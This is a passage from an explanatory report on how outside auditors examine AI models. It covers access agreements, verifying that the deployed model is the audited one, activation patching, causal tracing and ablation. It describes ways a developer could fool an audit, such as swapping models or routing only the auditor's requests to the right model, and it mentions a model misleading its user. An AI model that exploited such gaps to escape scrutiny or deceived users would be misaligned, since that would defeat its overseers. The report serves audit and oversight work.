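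Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less access than OpenAI had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

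#### Why developers set limits

Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because malicious actors could use it and because some of it, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access could leak such information. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get around the filters. Even token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may have little experience of such work.

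Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, escorted visits and confidentiality agreements. These measures address theft and misuse better than commercial secrecy, because even an honest report of how a model works may reveal a trade secret.

### Running experiments without handing over the weights

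An auditor can change a model's activations without having a copy of its weights. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the system but cannot copy its weights.

A company can provide access by having the auditor work on site, on the company's machines. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered this the best format but thought it was not yet feasible. The agreements of autumn 2026 show that companies can arrange it, at least for small teams. The auditor still depends on the company's software, which may not support a particular intervention, and needs the company's permission to take results away.

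A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer loads the weights into it, and the auditor loads the prompts and the test code. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the prompts. Hiding the prompts makes it harder for the developer to prepare its model for the test. But Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

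Remote execution is simpler. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a US research service that runs large models on shared hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced the pair in 2024. A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary laptop, NNsight turns it into a list of operations, and NDIF carries them out and sends back the values requested. For one pair of prompts in the shopping example, the operations would be:

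1. Run the prompt that names Norvane as the sponsor, and save the outputs of the attention heads in layers 18 to 24 at the last token.
2. Run the prompt that names Pellworth, replacing the same outputs with the saved ones.
3. Return the logits for "Norvane" and "Dorrick".

The weights and saved activations stay on the server, and the auditor receives two numbers. NDIF hosts models with public weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to run a similar service itself. The developer could limit how much data each request returns to prevent leaks. An auditor could still run this test with only a few logits per prompt, but to train a probe they would need many full activations or permission to train it on the server.

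Someone working remotely should also check that the server carries out interventions correctly. Patching an activation back into the run it came from should change nothing. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last token, after the final layer, with the one from another prompt should reproduce that prompt's logits, apart from tiny rounding differences. If either test fails, the server is not intervening correctly, but a server that passes both could still be running the wrong model.

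### Checking that it is the deployed model

An evaluator normally cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The company might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the replies.

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string. If the hash of the weights the auditor examined matches the hash of the file on the company's production servers, the two files are almost certainly identical. The match does not show that the servers run that file, or that they run it without additions, such as a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.

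A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Companies often quantise a model before deploying it, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. The quantised copy has a different hash and slightly different activations. In that case, the auditor should ask for the quantised file and repeat the main interventions on it, because rounding the weights may remove a small effect found in the original.

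Hardware attestation can connect the file to a running machine. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer, which they use to sign a record of the software they have loaded. If that software checks the hash of the weights before running the model, the signed record is evidence that this machine is running those weights. The auditor must trust the manufacturer and inspect the software. Each record covers only the machine that produced it, and a company may send some customers' requests to other machines.

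An auditor can also send the same prompts to the examined model and to the public service, then compare the outputs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test for this and applied it to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 produced outputs measurably different from those of the weights Meta had released. The test does not identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a hidden instruction or further training. Even if the outputs match, the models may differ on prompts that nobody tried, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model from its output alone unreliable.

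Anthropic and its academic partners have built a stronger check, FlashProve. The provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to a set of weights, which acts as a fingerprint that it cannot later change. The provider can then prove that the committed model generated a given reply, without revealing the weights. An auditor who watched the provider make the commitment from the examined weights could use these proofs to check that the public service's replies come from those weights.

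The method works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec, the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes at least 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Anthropic does not guarantee that the code exactly matches the protocol whose security its team proved.

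At that cost a company would not prove every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose the company secretly used another model for a share p of its requests. The chance that n randomly chosen requests would all miss the substitution is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, checking 300 requests would expose the substitution about 95 per cent of the time and take about an hour and a half. The calculation assumes that the company cannot predict which requests the auditor will choose. If the auditor's requests looked unusual, the company could send only those to the right model.

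Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour, because customers use a product built around the model. Most products add a system prompt, which is instructions that the model reads before the customer's message. If the deployed shopping assistant's system prompt included an instruction to favour the sponsor, an audit of the model alone would miss what may be the largest influence on its advice. Filters can also block or replace replies after the model has written them, so the auditor needs the filter settings as well as the system prompt.

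A company can edit a system prompt in minutes without changing the weights, and it can replace the weights the day after an audit. A hash or signed record describes the model only at one moment. To cover a longer period, the auditor would have to repeat the checks at times the company cannot predict, and each time also compare the system prompt and filters.

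## Copying activations between runs: activation patching

An auditor with write access to the right model can run activation patching, the method used in the invented test of the shopping assistant. The code is short, but the result depends on several choices, and researchers who choose differently can name different components as responsible.

### The procedure on one sentence

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from one small task, indirect-object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", because John is the one giving. A basic experiment has six steps:

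1. Choose a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both have the same number of tokens, so every position in one matches a position in the other.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (save) the output of every attention head.
3. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
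4. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its cached value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
5. Record the new logit difference and normalise it, so that results from different prompts are comparable.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every head, and average over many pairs of sentences.

The usual normalisation, with LD for logit difference, is

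normalised effect = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the counterfactual prompt and −1.4 after the patch, the effect is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the sweep takes 144 patched runs per pair. To find out at which token each head matters, an auditor must patch the 14 positions separately, which takes 2,016 runs. The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as a large effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) counts a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

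On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the same task. The gap probably arises because the logit difference compares only the two names, while the model may give a higher probability to another word, such as "the".

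### The circuit behind the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to a circuit, a set of components and connections that they proposed as the mechanism. It contains 26 attention heads, which together seem to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the usual notation, L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

- Three duplicate token heads register, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where. Four induction heads do the same by another route, with the help of two previous token heads.
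- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the last token, where it turns the next group of heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.
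- Eight backup name mover heads take over some of the copying if a researcher disables the name movers, an example of self-repair.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find these connections. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, but path patching sends the copied activation to only one chosen later component, and the other components receive the original value. This can show whether one head influences another directly or only through a third.

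Wang and colleagues also tested the roles they had assigned to the heads. When they fed a name directly through the name movers' weights, it came out among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The circuit discards repeated names, so the model should do worse when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

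### Choosing the prompts

A model does many things at once when it reads a sentence. Nanda explains in *how to think about activation patching* that GPT-2 small has to recognise the text as English, work out that a name should come next, and raise the score of every name it has seen. It does all of this in the same way on two closely matched prompts, so copying activations between them doesn't change these steps. The experiment detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

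Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names in this task. Adapted to the sentence about Mary and John, they include:

| Change to the clean prompt | Names in order | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the second "John" | Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Swap the two names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, with its position fixed |
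| Use new names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Bob | Where the model represents the particular names |
| Use three different names | Alice, Bob, Carol | Everything that depends on a name being repeated |

Zhang and Nanda found that this choice could decide which heads appeared at all. When they changed only the second "John", they missed two of the three name movers. When they replaced the first "Mary" and the first "John" with unrelated names, they found all three, but none of the S-inhibition heads. Some of their results, each an average over 500 sentences, were:

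| Names changed | Method | Score | Heads that seem to help | Heads that seem to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Another name | Logit difference | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Second "John" | Another name | Probability | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7 |
| Second "John" | Random noise | Logit difference | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
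| Second "John" | Random noise | Probability | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
| First "Mary" and first "John" | Other names | Logit difference | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| First "Mary" and first "John" | Other names | Probability | L9H9 | None |

Every head in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit, so none of the settings wrongly flagged a head. But no setting came close to finding the whole circuit. An auditor who has only one sweep from a developer should therefore not assume that a component missing from it is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these help identify what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

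### Counterfactual words or random noise

In their causal traces, Meng and colleagues used random noise instead of counterfactual prompts. Its standard deviation was three times that of the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt, whereas a counterfactual needs a second subject with the same number of tokens. However, the model never received such noisy vectors in training, and the noise may disrupt computation unrelated to the fact.

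Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 matched pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring MLPs peaked sharply around layer 16 with noise, but with counterfactual subjects the peak was two to five times lower and hard to distinguish from nearby layers. But when GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, counterfactual numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did.

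On the task with Mary and John, noise made head L0H10 seem to hurt the model's performance, although other evidence shows that this head helps detect the repeated name. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When another name replaced the second "John", they attended just as strongly to the remaining "John". With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half of the clean logit difference in the noised runs, but all of it in the runs with the replaced name.

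Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend counterfactual words wherever suitable ones exist. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the method is sensitive to the amount of noise, because the model may still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. A developer that relies on a noise-based trace should at least repeat it with counterfactual prompts.

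### Choosing the score

Probability is easy to explain to outsiders, but it responds unevenly to changes inside the model. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is a steadier measure because each component adds a term to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the sum of those terms.

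Using probability as the metric can also hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", the average probability of "Mary" fell to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, so they missed it using probability but found it using the logit difference. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they missed both negative heads using probability. An auditor of the shopping assistant who used probability could similarly overlook the parts of the model that offset its preference for the sponsor.

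The logit difference has a weakness too, because it can count damage to the model as partial recovery. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual one. A patch that breaks the model and makes both names equally likely moves it to 0, which the formula treats as recovering half of the clean behaviour. An auditor can catch this by looking at the two logits separately, to see whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" only fell. The auditor can also check the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since they take almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the scores disagree.

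### How much to copy at once

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large pieces first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, then individual heads and MLPs, then neurons, and finally paths. An auditor can also patch only part of an activation, such as a single direction, but this requires further assumptions about how the model represents concepts.

Researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers together because single layers show little effect. In tracing factual recall, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window of MLPs together with the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. The joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, while MLPs patched one at a time showed only a weak peak. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the larger patch may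 block corrupted information that would otherwise leak back in. Either way, the result describes the whole window, so a developer cannot cite it as evidence about the middle layer.

### Noising and denoising

The six steps above describe denoising, which copies clean activations into a counterfactual run. Noising copies counterfactual activations into a clean run. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. The names refer only to the direction of copying, and neither method requires random noise.

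The two can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a model in which component C produces the output from two earlier components, A and B:

| How C works | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | Breaks the output |
| C needs either A or B | Restores the output | No effect, because B is still right |

A researcher who only denoises will miss A and B in the first model, whose pattern occurs in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one. In the second model, a researcher who only noises will miss them. That pattern occurs when several heads do the same job.

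They also give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, but denoising restores it only at the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the work of earlier components. A developer who restores a late component and sees the behaviour return might claim that the behaviour is located there. That claim would omit the earlier components that produced the late one's activation.

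### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out exactly how much noising and denoising differ. Their result requires four runs. Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the counterfactual prompt, z is the component's activation, and y is the logit difference.

| Run | Prompt the model reads | Source of the component's activation | Output |
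|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | y(x, z(x)) |
| Noised | Clean | Counterfactual | y(x, z(x′)) |
| Denoised | Counterfactual | Clean | y(x′, z(x)) |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | y(x′, z(x′)) |

The noising effect is what the clean run loses when the component takes its counterfactual value:

noising effect = y(x, z(x)) − y(x, z(x′))

The denoising effect is what the counterfactual run gains when the component takes its clean value:

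denoising effect = y(x′, z(x)) − y(x′, z(x′))

Both measure the same change in the same component. They differ only in what the rest of the model is reading. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

interaction = y(x, z(x)) − y(x, z(x′)) − y(x′, z(x)) + y(x′, z(x′))

and therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The derivation uses only subtraction, so it holds for any component of any model. The interaction is zero when the component makes the same difference regardless of what the rest of the model is doing. This rarely happens in a transformer, because the residual stream carries other information past every component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output.

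Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,000 pairs in which the counterfactual sentence used three unrelated names. The name mover L9H9 had a denoising effect of 2.575 logits and an interaction of −2.281, so its noising effect was

2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

L9H9 makes a large difference when nothing else in the model favours "Mary", and a small one when the rest of the model is already reading the clean sentence. It ranked first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Other heads changed places even more:

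| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

L9H6 seems to help the model by one measure and hurt it by the other. L8H6 helps very little by itself because it works by directing the name movers, which have no clean information to act on in the counterfactual run. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so a claim such as "L8H6 is the most important head" has no definite meaning without specifying the measure.

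These are averages, and the effect varies a great deal between individual sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the average effect.

#### Effects of groups

Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of changing many heads together. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads by giving each its activation from the counterfactual prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they ablated only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by 4.75. Ablating only the circuit caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

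The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so on balance they were helping. Once the circuit had been ablated, removing them raised the logit difference by 1.08, because they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. What the rest of the model contributes therefore depends on whether the proposed mechanism is running, which matters for a developer that wants to show it has found the whole mechanism by removing everything else.

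#### Why similar prompts reduce the problem

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then ranked all the heads of several models by noising and by denoising, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For subject–verb agreement, where the counterfactual changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. For Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With the unrelated names, the correlation for GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year.

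The reason lies in the size of the interaction, which cannot exceed the product of three quantities:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component's output) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the later layers)

Curvature here means how far the later layers' response departs from linear. If two prompts are nearly the same, the component and its surroundings both change little, so the product of the two changes is even smaller. Halving both changes cuts the limit to a quarter if the curvature stays the same. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

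This also explains why earlier work gave little warning of the interaction. Vaidvanathan et al. note that Vig et al. assumed no interaction in their gender-bias study and found little on one dataset, where the prompts differed by a single pronoun. Researchers also often test their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, and the interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 such models. A method that does well on those models may do worse on an ordinary one.

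However, swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both sentences, so the activations of components that detect repetition hardly change. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including L5H5, which came second when the counterfactual used three unrelated names. An auditor who picks only very similar prompts will get consistent rankings but may miss part of the mechanism.

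#### What to do about it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and using it as a diagnostic rather than trying to eliminate it. Ranking heads by denoising alone removes the interaction, but then nearly all of the heads that detect the repeated name drop out of the top 26. Ranking by noising alone lowers the rank of heads that do similar work to one another. When the interaction is small, noising and denoising agree, and a conclusion about a single component is safer. When it is large, the component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components, so the experimenter should patch groups of components.

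A negative interaction often points to redundancy, and a positive one to a component that works only in combination with others, but the sign does not identify the other components involved. For example, disabling the name movers barely changed the effects of three backup heads, even though those heads had negative interactions that might suggest they were standing in for the name movers.

Measuring the interaction for single components takes only one noising sweep and one denoising sweep. Groups are much harder to cover, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and vastly more groups of three or more. The authors think that sorting components by function first could narrow the search, but they concede that only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction.

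In the shopping example, the auditor copied activations from the Norvane prompt into the Pellworth run. Copying activations from the Pellworth prompt into the Norvane run would show whether advice given under Norvane's sponsorship also depends on that component. If the two results differed widely, the auditor should report both and avoid describing either as the component's share of the bias.

### From tracing a fact to changing it

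A company might say that it traced a false or harmful answer to certain layers and fixed the problem by editing them. The best-studied version of this argument concerns facts.

Causal tracing is denoising with random noise as the corruption. Meng and colleagues used it to identify middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name as a likely site of factual recall. To test this, they restored a clean state early in the network while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the early state then lost most of its ability to recover the right answer, as one would expect if the MLPs recall the fact. Freezing attention in the same way caused no comparable loss.

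Meng and colleagues then used this result to build an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's weight matrix as a memory in which a key, representing the subject, retrieves a value that encodes facts about it. For example, ROME can alter the matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that leads the model to output "Paris". The edits worked well, and the team took this as evidence that the middle layers store facts.

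In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested that inference one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many seemed to lie outside the layers researchers usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that trace most strongly to that layer. But the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and near zero in most other layers.

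Edits with ROME achieved an average of 99 per cent of the largest possible change at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. An editor could therefore have ignored the tracing results and always used layer 6 with almost no loss of success.

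Inserting a new fact may be a different task from finding an old one, so the researchers also tested erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model answer correctly despite the noise used in tracing. They repeated the tests with four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. It was most useful for the task with noise, which is the most similar to tracing and has little practical use.

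Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information passes during a run, while an edit at another layer can override it. They do not conclude that the traces are wrong, and tracing also helped establish which token to edit. They tested short factual prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship between tracing and editing could differ for other behaviours or larger models.

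Later work suggests that it does vary. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than the traces indicated. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed with the traces in both models, so faulty traces are unlikely to explain the weaker correlation in Dream.

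*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a more practical test on AI agents. The researchers trained models on an overseer's corrections, either with ordinary fine-tuning or by updating only the layers where they had located the failures. In a Qwen model, the localised version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left the overseer with slightly more to correct (a burden of 0.225 against 0.205) but did less damage to behaviour that had been right before.

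When a developer makes a targeted change in behaviour with a local edit, that is also poor evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that it is little or no evidence, because in their example the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change the behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model. They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at each chosen location.

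A developer that says "we located and fixed it" is therefore making two claims that need separate evidence. For the location, an auditor should ask for patching results in both directions, with the prompt pairs, the score and the size of the patch. For the fix, the auditor should test the edited model on prompts that the developer did not use. If a company has corrected its model's answers about Paris, the correction should still hold when the questions are reworded, and it should not change the answers about Marseille.

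The company may also argue that the fix will last because it changed the source of the problem. To support that, it would need to make equally large edits at other layers, including some chosen at random, and show that they work less well or cause more damage. If they work just as well, the company may still have fixed the behaviour on the prompts tested, but that doesn't prove where the behaviour came from.

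## Removing components: ablation and its controls

Activation patching tests whether a component carries the difference between two prompts, while ablation tests whether the model can still produce a behaviour without that component. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same component. For example, patching between the two versions of the sentence about Mary and John can't reveal the part of GPT-2 small that makes it predict a name, but without that part the model would no longer answer correctly.

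Ablation also works without a counterfactual prompt. This helps an auditor study cases such as a long conversation in which a model misleads its user, where there is no obvious counterpart with matching tokens. The experimenter must still replace the component's output with some value, because later layers take that value as input, and the choice of value can change the result.

### Choosing the replacement value

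Researchers commonly choose among four replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage on average. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced this method.

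Suppose a component adds 6, 8, 8 and 14 to the right answer's score on four equally common prompts, and affects nothing else. If damage means the average distance between the old score and the new one, the four methods disagree:

| Method | Replacement value | Change on each prompt | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6, 8, 8, 14 | 9 |
| Resample | 6, 8, 8 or 14, at random | Depends on the draw | 3 |
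| Mean | 9 | 3, 1, 1, 5 | 2.5 |
| Optimal | 8 | 2, 0, 0, 6 | 2 |

Most of the damage from zero ablation comes from removing the same amount that the component adds on every prompt, which carries no information about any particular prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation causes damage. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation from a sentence about Alice may make later layers process the current sentence as if it were about Alice.

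Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. Write g(a) for the average damage when the constant a replaces the component's output, and a* for the best constant. If the experimenter instead draws a replacement A at random, without regard to the prompt, the expected damage is

E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose their replacement without regard to the prompt, so any damage they do beyond g(a*) comes from spoofing. On the task with Mary and John, optimal ablation of the median component in GPT-2 small did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. The usual methods were therefore measuring mostly spoofing.

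Finding the best constant takes a separate search for each component and set of prompts, and even that constant may slightly distort the computation in later layers. An auditor who can't run the search could use both mean and resample ablation and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

The code can also remove the wrong thing. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, so an experimenter has to zero a head's output before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed values after it, which removed an arbitrary slice of the mixture. On GPT-2 small, the correlation between the effects measured by the wrong and the corrected versions was only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. An auditor who uses a developer's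 interface should check where it intervenes.

### When other components make up for the loss

Self-repair can make an important component look dispensable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's own output raised the score of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

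In most layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's own contribution would by itself, even though ablation can also disrupt everything downstream. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could teach a model to compensate, but this model was trained without it.

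Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of a model called Pythia-1B. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. An auditor therefore cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

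Some of this "repair" is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the other contributions are larger after the division. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Some neurons also partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

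Cancellation of this kind is common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers partly reverse the previous layer's output in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. When they scaled a layer's output from zero to twice its normal size, the strength of the next layer's reversal changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so ablation results from GPT-2 may not hold for newer models.

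### Removing several components at once

When backup heads compensate for an ablation, the obvious remedy is to ablate them too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference, initially 2.57, fell by only 0.28. When they also ablated the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

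They could do this because earlier work had identified the backups. An auditor without that knowledge would have to search through groups of heads. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads and about 2 × 10^43 groups across all sizes.

Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from components that the auditor already suspects. They ablate every other head with and without the suspected components in place, and rank the heads by how much more effect their ablation has when those components are missing. Starting from the three name movers, this takes 284 runs per prompt. A known backup outranked another head chosen at random 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when they started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended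 on removing the name movers in particular.

The search depends on a good starting group and could miss a backup that acts only when another backup is also removed. The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the heads they had found at their normal values. The logit difference then fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had been compensating. An auditor can likewise hold a component's suspected backups at their normal values to measure how much the component matters when they can't compensate for its removal.

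### When the replacement itself does the damage

Self-repair makes ablation understate a component's importance, but an unnatural replacement value can make ablation overstate it. For example, a component that always outputs either 1 or −1 may average 0, a value it never takes. Mean ablation would then put the network into a state that no prompt produces.

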